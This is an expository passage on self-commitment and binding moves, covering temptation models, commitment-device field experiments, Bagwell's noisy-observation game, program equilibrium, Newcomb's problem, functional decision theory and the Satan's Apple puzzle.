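In the β–δ model, removing an option helps only if the later self would have taken it. Yet people sometimes want to be rid of a temptation that they are sure they could resist, because resisting is unpleasant. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a model of this. As Noor (2005), in *Commitment and Self-Control*, restates it, the value of an option set *x* is

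*W*(*x*) = max [*U*(*a*) + *V*(*a*) − max *V*(*b*)]

where *a* is the option she chooses from *x* and *b* is the most tempting option in it. *U* measures how good an option would be if it were the only one, and *V* measures how tempting it is. When she chooses something less tempting than *b*, the difference in *V* is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a café serves soup and cake. For one customer, soup has a *U* of 10 and a *V* of 0, and cake has a *U* of 4 and a *V* of 3. If the café serves only soup, her lunch is worth 10. If it serves both, soup is worth 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 and cake is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. She orders the soup either way, but she would rather the café didn't serve cake. If the cake were more tempting, with a *V* of 8, soup would be worth 2 and cake would still be worth 4, so she would give in and order the cake.

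She has one fixed ranking of option sets, so her wish to avoid the cake doesn't come from a conflict between an earlier and a later self. If she orders the soup, her later self does what her earlier self hoped, but she still leaves the café worse off than if there had been no cake. In the β–δ model, she would be indifferent between the two cafés as long as she was certain to order soup in both. An observer who saw only what she ate could not tell that the cake had made her worse off.

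One can look for the difference by asking people to choose between sets of options, as Séverine Toussaert did in a laboratory experiment that Dean describes. She had 120 people watch a four-digit number on a screen and paid them $2 each time they reported it correctly when prompted. The temptation was to read a story about an incredible event in another participant's life, which meant giving up the pay for one of the five prompts. Before the task, each person ranked three arrangements: no story, the story, and a later choice between the two.

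Forty-three of the 120 participants ranked "no story" first, having the choice second and the story last, like the customer who resists the cake. Only one of those 43 predicted that someone with the same ranking would read the story if given the choice, so most of them wanted to avoid a temptation that they expected to overcome. Another 41 participants ranked having the choice first. When Toussaert took into account what people would pay for their preferred arrangement, the original 43 fell to 28.

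### When committing takes self-control

If people found temptation so unpleasant, one would expect them to pay a lot to avoid it. Noor cites an estimate by Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman that a perfect way of committing one's finances would be worth 36% of consumption to a twenty-year-old. But he also lists signs that people don't value commitment nearly so much. American retirement accounts have penalties for early withdrawal, which should appeal to anyone who wants to bind a later self. When a 1986 reform removed the tax benefits for people on higher incomes, contributions fell by 62%, although the penalties stayed the same. Christmas accounts pay competitive interest, though customers who valued the restriction would accept less. And many alcoholics who say they want treatment with disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, don't keep taking it.

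Noor explains this by changing Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption that only immediate consumption is tempting. Under their assumption, a customer can calmly pick the café without cake. Noor lets the menu itself tempt her, because it offers a chance of cake later. Ignoring discounting, she picks the café whose menu *y* has the highest *W*(*y*) + γ*V̄*(*y*), where *V̄*(*y*) is the *V* of the most tempting item on the menu and γ measures how strongly a later temptation attracts her now.

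Suppose the cake has a *V* of 8. The soup-only café scores 10. The café with both has a *W* of 4, because she would give in, and a *V̄* of 8. If γ is 0.5, the café with both scores 4 + 4 = 8, so she goes to the soup-only café, though walking past the other one takes some effort. If γ is 0.9, it scores 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, so she goes in for the cake instead of committing to soup, although she foresees the problem perfectly and thinks the soup-only café would be better for her.

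This gives some support to Elster's condition that binding oneself must meet less resistance than the later decision would. The condition also fits the patients on disulfiram, who have to commit again with every pill, often when they already want a drink. It isn't needed to explain the retirement accounts, because people who expect to save anyway, or who worry they may need the money, would also lose interest once the tax benefit ended.

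### Savings accounts

Economists have measured the demand for commitment devices by offering people real ones. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so it differed only in the restriction. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened an account.

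After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. This average includes people who refused the account, and the difference equals about 80% of the offer group's initial savings. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Bank staff had visited a third group just to encourage saving, and the average difference between that group and the offer group could easily have been due to chance. But clients in the offer group were about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to raise their savings by at least a fifth, so the account probably did help some people.

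The account restricted withdrawals but didn't require anyone to keep saving. Half of those who opened one never added to the minimum deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 who had chosen a target balance reached it within the year. Of the 110 clients whose chosen date had come, 109 left their savings in the scheme. They may have been pleased with it, or withdrawing 100 pesos may not have been worth a trip to the bank.

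Ashraf and colleagues had also asked the clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient only when the smaller sum was available now were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. For men, the difference was about 5 points and could have been chance. This is some evidence that people with present bias know they have it. But the account may also have attracted people who wanted to protect their savings from relatives rather than from their own later spending.

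John's experiment, also on Mindanao, tested an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly instalments and a penalty, payable to charity, that clients chose themselves. The bank offered this account to half of 913 people on low incomes. It offered another quarter the kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had used, and the rest neither. Hofmann (John's earlier name) explained on a World Bank blog that a client who fell three or more deposits behind lost the account and had to pay the penalty.

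The instalment account was less popular but more effective. 27% took it, compared with 42% for the locked account. By the dates people had set for their goals, offering the instalment account had raised average savings by 429 pesos, and offering the locked account had raised them by 148. The control group had saved 27 pesos.

Yet 55% of those who took the instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. John thinks it more likely that many had chosen penalties too small to work, like Ines with her fine of 1.6, than that they had bad luck. Job loss or illness could have caused some of the defaults, but those would have happened at different times, and most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan.

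The differences between clients fit this explanation. John estimated how well clients understood their own time inconsistency by combining a measure of it with a measure of the temptation they reported. Among equally inconsistent clients, those who understood their inconsistency better were less likely to take the account. If they did take it, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less often.

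### Cigarettes

Quitting smoking is a clearer goal than saving, and a bank can check whether someone has met it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, had bank staff approach smokers in the street, again on Mindanao, and offer 781 of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got all their money back, but if they failed, it all went to charity. Eighty-three people (11%) signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

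A year after the offer, staff gave participants a surprise smoking test. No deposits depended on the result, so nobody had a reason to stop smoking for a few days just to pass. People offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what one assumes about those who didn't take the test. Their pass rate was about a third higher than the control group's. Another group, which had received cards with pictures of diseased lungs and similar images, showed no significant effect.

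It is harder to say how much the contract did for those who signed it. In the largest wave of the experiment, 18.7% of those tested in the offer group passed, against 13.7% in the control group. Only about nine of the people who passed had signed a contract. Even if none of the nine would have stopped smoking without it, they would account for about three of the five points. The rest must have come from chance, or from people who turned the contract down but whom the offer prompted to try. (Karlan was president of stickK, a company that sells commitment contracts online, and Zinman was one of its advisers, as they disclose.)

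Of those who signed, 66% failed the six-month test and lost their money. They had deposited about 280 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. These figures don't show whether the small deposits made them fail or whether they stopped depositing once they saw that they would fail. Giné and colleagues add that some of those who failed may have smoked less for a while, or may have known the odds and thought a serious attempt was worth the money.

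Failure is common with other devices too. In John's review of earlier studies, only 20% of people who bet on losing weight won their bets, and the average stake was $143. In another study, which had one of the better results, 63% of gym members who had pledged never to go 14 days without a visit kept their pledge.

### Work contracts

People might do better with a device for something they do every day. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a year-long experiment with data entry workers in Mysore, India, who earned a fixed amount for each field they typed and collected their pay once a week. On some days the workers could set themselves a target, earning the usual rate if they reached it and half that rate if they missed it. Economists call such a contract dominated, because it never pays more than the usual one and sometimes pays less.

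When workers came in, they chose a target above zero 36% of the time. According to Dean, having the option raised output by 120 fields a day, compared with an average of about 5,300. Kaur and colleagues report in an earlier abstract that using these contracts had as large an effect as an 18% increase in the rate per field.

The timing of the offer seems to have mattered. The option raised output by 156 fields when workers chose the evening before and by 84 when they chose the same morning, though the smaller increase could have been chance. One would expect this difference from present bias, because in the evening all of the next day's effort is still in the future, while by morning some of it is immediate.

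Workers also typed more as payday came closer. The β–δ model explains why they should work harder on payday, when the reward is almost immediate. It explains less well why output rose gradually over the week, since with a δ close to 1 they should have valued the money about equally on each of the earlier days. But the workers whose output rose most before payday also gained most from the contracts and chose them most often. So, unlike in John's experiment, the people who took the device seem to have been the ones who needed it.

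### Gym contracts

A high take-up rate doesn't prove that people want to be bound. Carrera and colleagues asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8 times in the next four weeks, then repeated the question for 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment could never exceed the certain one, so members had a reason to choose it only if they wanted an incentive to go. Even so, 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

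Carrera and colleagues then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted it. In their later abstract, they report that about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. A few people may have been spending too much time at the gym, but it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would explain both choices.

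Some of the members may have liked saying yes, or assumed that anything a researcher offered must be good for them. Others may have misjudged what the contracts were worth. Mistakes like these push up the take-up rate of anything that few people want, even if they are equally common in both directions. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, 14% will end up taking it. (The 5% lose a tenth of their number, and a tenth of the other 95% join them.)

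Carrera and colleagues therefore also measured the wish for self-control in a way that random mistakes wouldn't distort on average. A member who expects to go eight times gains $8 from an offer of an extra dollar per visit. If she would pay $10 for that offer, the other $2 is what she would pay to make her later self go more often. By this measure, members valued each additional visit by their later selves at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. But the members who most wanted their later selves to go more often were no more likely than others to choose the contracts.

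The contracts increased gym attendance. Members assigned the payment for 12 visits made about 3.5 extra visits over the four weeks. But many missed their targets and lost the $80, and others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left people who took them worse off on average, by about $8 for the 8-visit contract, $19 for the 12-visit contract and $11 for the 16-visit contract. A small payment to everyone for each visit would have produced the same amount of exercise with less waste.

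### How far people foresee their later selves

Refusing a commitment device is weak evidence about a person's foresight. She may refuse because she has no self-control problem, doesn't know she has one, knows but needs to stay flexible, or finds committing itself too hard. Take-up also depends on terms that have nothing to do with self-knowledge, such as whose money is at risk. In the studies that Dean lists, average take-up of contracts with a penalty was 22% when people risked their own money and 47% when they risked money from the experimenters.

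Default is more informative, since most people don't sign a contract in order to lose money. The clients who stopped right after their first deposit almost certainly misjudged something, but it could have been their income or how hard it was to get to the bank, rather than their patience.

The most direct test is to compare what people predict they will do with what they do. The gym members overestimated how often they would go. Carrera and colleagues used their forecasts, their actual visits and what they would pay for an incentive to go to estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average β̃ of 0.84. The members therefore expected only about a third of the present bias they had. Someone with these numbers would expect to keep Ines's dental appointment, since −6 + 0.84 × 8 = 0.72. On the day, the appointment would be worth −6 + 0.55 × 8 = −1.6 to her, and she would stay at home. Because she had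 expected to go, she would have turned down a fine for missing it that might have got her there.

Learning to predict their own behavior better doesn't always make people want a commitment device. Carrera and colleagues showed some members how often they had gone before, and told them that people at their gym tended to expect too many visits. The average β̃ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and fewer of these members took the contracts for more visits. In Mysore, by contrast, the workers with the strongest payday effects chose targets more often as they gained experience. This may be partly because their work was more predictable than gym attendance. A typist who knows roughly how many fields she can enter tomorrow risks little by setting a modest target, but a gym member can't know which weeks she will be ill or away.

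## When others see or predict the later choice

The baker and Bennett's player *a* had stable preferences and still gained from losing an option, because the other side saw the binding move perfectly and responded to it. Real observers make mistakes, don't bother to look, or can't tell how strong a commitment is. Game theorists disagree about how much of the gain remains in these cases.

### Bagwell's game

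Bagwell took up the observer who makes occasional mistakes in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). His example is a small table of payoffs, to which one can add a story. Lena and Finn both brew beer for the same festival. Lena can brew a large batch or an ordinary one, and Finn can brew a small batch or an ordinary one. Lena's payoff comes first. (S and C stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two early theorists of competition between producers.)

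| | Finn: small batch (S) | Finn: ordinary batch (C) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lena: large batch (S) | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Lena: ordinary batch (C) | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, Lena does better with an ordinary batch whatever Finn does, because she gets 6 instead of 5 or 4 instead of 3. Finn can work this out, so he brews an ordinary batch too, and each gets 4.

Now suppose Lena brews first and Finn looks into her tanks before he starts. If he sees a large batch, he gets 2 by brewing a small one and 1 by brewing an ordinary one, so he brews a small one and she gets 5. If he sees an ordinary batch, he brews an ordinary batch too and she gets 4. She therefore brews a large batch. Once Finn has cut back, she would rather switch to an ordinary batch and get 6, but it's too late to switch, and he cut back only because he knew it would be.

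Suppose instead that Finn relies on a neighbour's report, which is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that Lena has brewed a large batch, he will dismiss a report of an ordinary one as a mistake, so he brews a small batch whatever he hears. But then Lena should brew an ordinary batch and get 6, so his certainty was misplaced. If he is certain that she has brewed an ordinary batch, he again ignores the report, and she can't do better than brew one. The only equilibrium in pure strategies (where neither of them randomises) is therefore for both to brew ordinary batches and get 4.

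The argument works equally well if the neighbour is wrong once in a million reports, because Finn can always dismiss an unexpected report as a mistake, which he couldn't do with something he had seen for certain. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

### The reply with mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens answered in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomise. Suppose Lena brews a large batch 99% of the time and an ordinary one 1% of the time. When Finn hears "ordinary", the neighbour may have misreported a large batch (0.99 × 0.01) or correctly reported an ordinary one (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so Finn expects 2.5 from either batch he could brew and is willing to randomise. When he hears "large", he always brews a small batch.

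For this to be an equilibrium, Finn has to make Lena indifferent too. If the neighbour is wrong with probability ε, Lena brews a large batch with probability 1 − ε, and Finn answers a report of "ordinary" with a small batch with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) derives these formulas for a similar game, and the formulas also hold for Bagwell's payoffs. With 1% noise, Finn brews a small batch after 49% of the "ordinary" reports, and Lena gets 4.99 on average, only 0.01 less than she would without noise. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. At that limit, Lena would still get 4.5 on average.

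Turocy's calculation also gives a third equilibrium, in which Lena brews a large batch only 1% of the time and gets 4.01. The dispute is over which of the three to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens used a general theory for choosing among equilibria and selected the one worth 4.99. That equilibrium is awkward because Lena is indifferent between her two batches. She has no reason of her own to brew an ordinary one exactly 1% of the time, yet Finn takes the neighbour into account only because she does.

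Huck and Müller tested this on economics students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. They changed everyone's partner after every round.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing S in round 1 | In round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

More of the leaders facing noise chose S as they gained experience, whereas they should have given up on it if Bagwell's pure equilibrium described what people do. (Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders with perfect signals got bored and tried something different.) The groups were small and five rounds is a short time, but the trend clearly goes against Bagwell's prediction.

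Human error may help to explain it. Suppose Lena always means to brew a large batch but mistakenly brews an ordinary one 2% of the time, while the neighbour is still wrong 1% of the time. A report of "ordinary" is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so Finn should act on it. This gives Lena a reason to brew a large batch without randomising. The neighbour's errors remove her advantage only if the neighbour makes mistakes more often than she does.

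*The Fragility of Commitment* reports a similar pattern when observing is costly. If Finn has to pay a small fee to look into Lena's tanks, he won't look when he is already certain what he will find, and if he won't look, she should brew an ordinary batch. The value of commitment returns once the model allows for players who are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, restores it differently, by letting the second player in a contest buy a more or less precise signal. That model has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

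Noise would affect Bennett's trust game in much the same way. If *b* misread the binding move 1% of the time, no pure equilibrium would involve trust. But with the payoffs used earlier, there would be a mixed equilibrium in which *a* binds itself 99% of the time and gets 0.693 instead of 0.7.

### When the power to commit adds nothing

Lena could do even better by committing to a coin toss. Suppose Finn knows she has left her choice to a coin but can't see how it lands. At even odds he is indifferent, and if he then brews a small batch, she averages 5.5, more than she gets from a visible large batch. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to randomising in this way never does worse than in the simultaneous game.

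Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, identifies conditions under which committing adds nothing. He considers a principal who commits to a way of acting and an agent who gives a best reply. Let *V* be the most the principal can get from each possible commitment, assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. If the agent has finitely many strategies and *V* is continuous at its highest point, the principal could do equally well without committing. (Hancart also assumes that the principal can choose any mixture of its actions, and that the payoffs are suitably well behaved.)

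In Bagwell's game, *V* isn't continuous there. If the chance of a large batch falls slightly below one half, Finn switches to an ordinary batch, and Lena's average drops from 5.5 to about 3.5. She needs to commit because of this discontinuity. If she were free to choose again while Finn was brewing a small batch, she would ignore the coin and brew an ordinary batch to get 6, and Finn would expect this.

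A penalty kick has no such cliff. Suppose the striker scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and misses otherwise. If she commits to shooting left with probability *p*, the keeper dives towards the more likely side, and she scores with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Her chance of scoring peaks at one half when *p* = ½ and falls gradually on either side. She can also score half the time without committing, by shooting unpredictably. Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cliff does not by itself prove that commitment is valuable.

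Other people may see that someone has made a commitment without knowing how strong it is. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies this with a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate *r*. The investor puts in an amount *i*, which costs him *i* + *i*²/2 and gains the borrower 2*i*. She then either repays *i* + *ri* or defaults, in which case a court gives her savings to the investor. The more she has saved, the less tempted she is to default.

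If the investor is sure of repayment, he invests *i* = *r*, where *r* is the rate the borrower offers, and she gets *r* − *r*². Her best rate is one half, which gives her 0.25. But she would then owe 0.75, so the offer is credible only if she has at least that much to lose. A borrower known to have savings of 0.1 can credibly offer a rate of only about 0.092, which gives her 0.083.

Now suppose the investor can't see each borrower's savings, which are 1 for 80% of borrowers and 0.1 for the rest. In one equilibrium, all borrowers offer a rate of 0.5 and the investor puts in only 0.2. The rich borrowers repay and get 0.1, while the poor ones default, lose their savings and get 0.3.

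Li argues that this arrangement isn't stable:

1. A rich borrower could offer a rate slightly below 0.2 instead.
2. Even if the investor trusted that offer completely, he would invest slightly less than 0.2, and a poor borrower who made it would get slightly less than the 0.3 she already has.
3. The investor should therefore conclude that a rich borrower made the offer.
4. If he does, the rich borrower gets about 0.16 instead of 0.1, so she will make it.

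The third step applies the Intuitive Criterion, a rule that observers shouldn't attribute a surprising move to someone who could not possibly gain from it. Li proves that in every equilibrium satisfying this rule, all borrowers offer 0.092 and get 0.083, as they would if everyone knew their savings were only 0.1. Both kinds of borrower and the investor would prefer the arrangement that failed.

The general theorem assumes that the principal always wants more from the agent, that getting more increases her temptation to renege, that reneging weakens the agent's incentive, and that stronger incentives cost her more to honour. It also covers only a single deal, and earlier work on repeated relationships found that hidden commitment power does affect the contract. The conclusion also relies on investors reasoning as the Intuitive Criterion requires, which some may doubt.

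If Li is right, a credit rating helps a borrower only by raising the worst case. A certificate showing that she has at least 0.5 would raise her payoff from 0.083 to 0.232, and she would get no more even if she had 1. Something similar may apply to binding moves that people can reverse. The baker gains little from having customers who would demand a fortune to release her from her contract if the newcomer can't tell them from customers who would do it for a free loaf.

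### Programs that read one another

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a setting in which commitments are fully observable. Each player submits a computer program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the others' text before it chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

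Submitting a program is a binding move because it removes every action the program wouldn't take. Unlike brewing a large batch of beer, it can make a player's action depend on what the other player is bound to do. Lena could submit a program that brews an ordinary batch if Finn's program has a particular text, and a large batch otherwise. Finn could submit the program with that text, which brews a small batch if Lena's program is the one just described, and an ordinary batch otherwise. Lena would then get 6 and Finn would get 3. If only Lena changed her program, she would get at most 4, and if only Finn changed his, he would get at most 2.

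But programs that always brew ordinary batches are also an equilibrium, which gives each player 4 and which Finn would much prefer. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain nearly any outcome in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. Reading each other's commitments perfectly therefore makes many agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

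The exact-copy program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates without simulating further. Every program up the chain then copies that move. The chain ends after about 100 steps on average. Differences in the programs' wording don't matter. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates, and so loses out, only 1% of the time.

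### A driver who reads faces

A predictor can respond to a choice before it is made. In a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are stranded in a desert without cash and will soon die of thirst. A passing driver will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive, but she can't make you pay.

Suppose you value your life at $1,000,000 and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Your prospects in the desert are worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 if you would pay later, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if you wouldn't. But at the cash machine you are already safe, and paying only makes you $1,000 poorer. By backward induction you won't pay, so the driver, who predicts this, leaves you in the desert.

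In the desert, you would gladly sign an enforceable contract to pay the driver. Signing would be worthwhile even if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. A resolute chooser gets the ride without a contract, for the same reason that she can win Kavka's million for intending to drink the toxin. Paying the driver seems much less pointless than drinking the toxin, though, perhaps because most people feel they owe the driver the money. To exclude gratitude, one has to imagine a passenger who cares only about her survival and her money.

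### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---:|---:|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

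Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how things are likely to be, given that they take it. By that standard, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so they take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists consider only what the action can cause. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so they take both.

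Suppose the predictor makes her prediction on Tuesday, and a causal decision theorist learns about the arrangement on Monday. A locksmith offers to seal the open box so that the theorist can't take it on Wednesday, and the predictor will know about the seal. On Monday the seal can still affect the prediction. The theorist expects $990,000 with the seal and only $11,000 without it, because she knows that without it she will take both boxes on Wednesday. She would therefore pay the locksmith up to $979,000 to seal the box. On Wednesday, when the prediction has already been made, she would pay him up to $1,000 to break the seal.

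Her tastes don't change, since she wants as much money as possible on both Monday and Wednesday. But by Wednesday her choice of boxes can no longer influence what is in them. Like the baker, she wants to be bound before the other person acts and free afterwards.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction, where committing means turning your later self into an automaton that no longer makes a decision. He adds that evidential decision theorists have a similar problem if both boxes are transparent. Someone who can see whether the million is there learns nothing more about it from her choice, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. An evidential decision theorist would therefore want to bind her later self in that case too.

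A less drastic commitment might be enough. The LessWrong post *Pre-commitment* asks whether you need to arrange a penalty or can simply decide in advance, and concludes that anything counts as long as the predictor can detect it and you follow through. A mere decision is therefore more likely to work when someone can predict your choice than when they can only observe your actions. Finn could see only what Lena had done, but a good enough predictor can reward you for being reliable even though every option is still open.

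### Decision theory or commitment theory

Some decision theorists recommend taking one box and paying the driver without any seal or contract. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, you make the choice you would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation you were in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory from a related idea. Yudkowsky described an earlier version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where he advised choosing as though you controlled the output of an abstract computation. A predictor who has worked through the same computation will have reached the same answer, so by choosing one box you settle what she predicted.

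Another LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that these are really theories about commitment. Everyone agrees that it can be useful to bind yourself before a predictor acts. The post therefore proposes making one general commitment now: to do, in every future situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who keeps this "great commitment" takes one box, pays the driver, and refuses to pay a blackmailer who threatens only when he predicts that it will work. She need not claim that paying the driver is rational once she reaches the cash machine. The post leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and uses "commitment theory" for the study of how to force a later self to be irrational when that helps.

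The post tests this on a version of a case devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. You can see a real bomb in the left box and a glitter bomb in the right one, which would take you several hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the real bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one, and would otherwise have left the left box empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

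A functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns to death. The policy behind this choice looks sensible in advance. Someone who would take the right box will almost certainly spend hours cleaning, while someone who would take the left box has one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of dying and otherwise loses nothing. If burning to death is less than 10<sup>24</sup> times as bad as the cleaning, taking the left box is the better policy. But with the bomb in plain sight, the choice strikes many people as absurd. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called the recommendation "insane".

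On the commitment reading, such a person is being loyal to an earlier self who made a good bet and lost, though her choice at that moment is not a good one. This reading makes her easier to understand, and it lets critics accept the advice to commit in advance without accepting that the final choice is rational.

Defenders of the theories don't want to give up that claim. Commenting on the post, Dai objected that its author concedes too much by accepting that people should force their later selves to be irrational. Before accepting that, he would want to rule out a more elegant account of rationality, on which people should do what is rational at all times. The post's author agrees that the defenders are closer to the truth, and offers the commitment reading mainly to make their advice easier to accept.

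Another objection, made in a comment on *Can you control the past*, concerns causal decision theorists who rewrite their own way of deciding. They will take one box if the prediction came after the rewrite but both if it came before, even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite. The commenter finds it hardly sane that the date should matter so much. The commitment post's author replies that it makes almost no difference for humans, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough.

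The two readings also seem to imply different advice for someone who never made the commitment. Suppose a passenger who has never considered whether to pay reaches town because the driver misjudged her. A functional decision theorist would say that she should still pay. On the commitment reading, she has no earlier commitment to honour, and at most she should make one now in case she is stranded in a desert again. The post's claim that both readings recommend the same actions is therefore true only of people who have already committed.

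It is also unclear what the great commitment requires when other people make commitments too. One reader asked whether he had just precommitted to demanding $9 whenever he and a stranger must agree how to split $10. If the stranger has done the same, neither gets anything. "Whatever it would have been good to commit to" depends on what the other person has committed to, and the other person's best commitment depends on his in the same way.

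The great commitment isn't a binding move, because the imagined person in front of the bomb can still take the right-hand box, and only her attachment to her principle stops her. The driver and the predictor reward a reliable disposition to act in a certain way. Binding yourself is one way to acquire such a disposition, and the only one that causal decision theorists and their critics agree on.

### Satan's Apple

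An agent with stable preferences can also gain from binding itself when other people's expectations play no part. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) collects puzzles in which someone makes an infinite series of choices. In one, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven, to be taken later. Each evening God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts every time because it is a good one, so he never gets to Heaven.

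In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns numerical values to the outcomes in Satan's Apple, another of their puzzles. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the next 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the two-minute mark. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth ½, the second ¼ and the third ⅛. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

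Taking the first piece can't get Eve expelled, whatever she does about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more does no harm. Either way, she gains ½ by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

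Eve's problem differs from that of Andreou's saver, who always wanted to leave the saving to somebody later. Every later Eve has the same preferences as the first, and Eve can foresee the disaster. Backward induction doesn't help her, because there is no last piece to start from. If there were only a thousand pieces, she could safely eat them all.

A binding move would save her. If she could arrange at the start to take the first ten pieces and no more, she would get 1,023/1,024 and stay in Eden. (There is no best number of pieces, since eleven would be slightly better than ten, but she can get as close to 1 as she likes.)

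Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself, and that this isn't a failure of rationality. In a passage Meacham quotes, they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They reject the objection that her pattern of choices is irrational even if no single choice is, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences would give them no reason to do anything. If each of Eve's choices is rational, decision theorists have no grounds to criticize her.

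Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He distinguishes two senses of binding. An agent might have an extra act available that leads straight to the result of a plan, or might have the willpower to carry the plan out. Only the first would help Eve if she always follows standard decision theory, because carrying out a plan to stop after ten pieces would require her to refuse an eleventh that, according to the theory, she should take.

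He then points out that the Binding Principle would also excuse causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Critics often ask why causal decision theorists, if they are so clever, don't get the million. Under the principle, this question would no longer count against the theory, because causal decision theorists who could bind themselves before the prediction would get the million too.

Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to an earlier attempt to excuse odd results because they arise only for agents who can't randomise, and he thinks both fail for similar reasons. An agent who can neither randomise nor bind herself still has to do something, and one would expect a theory of rational choice to give her good advice too. Arntzenius and his colleagues could answer that it gives her the best advice available for each piece, and that no advice about a single piece could save her.

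*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the same puzzle, considers binding as one of several possible solutions. Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them through a series of trades. The paper argues that if all the solutions fail, being exploitable would no longer prove that a person's preferences are irrational, because Eve can be exploited this way although her preferences have no obvious defect.

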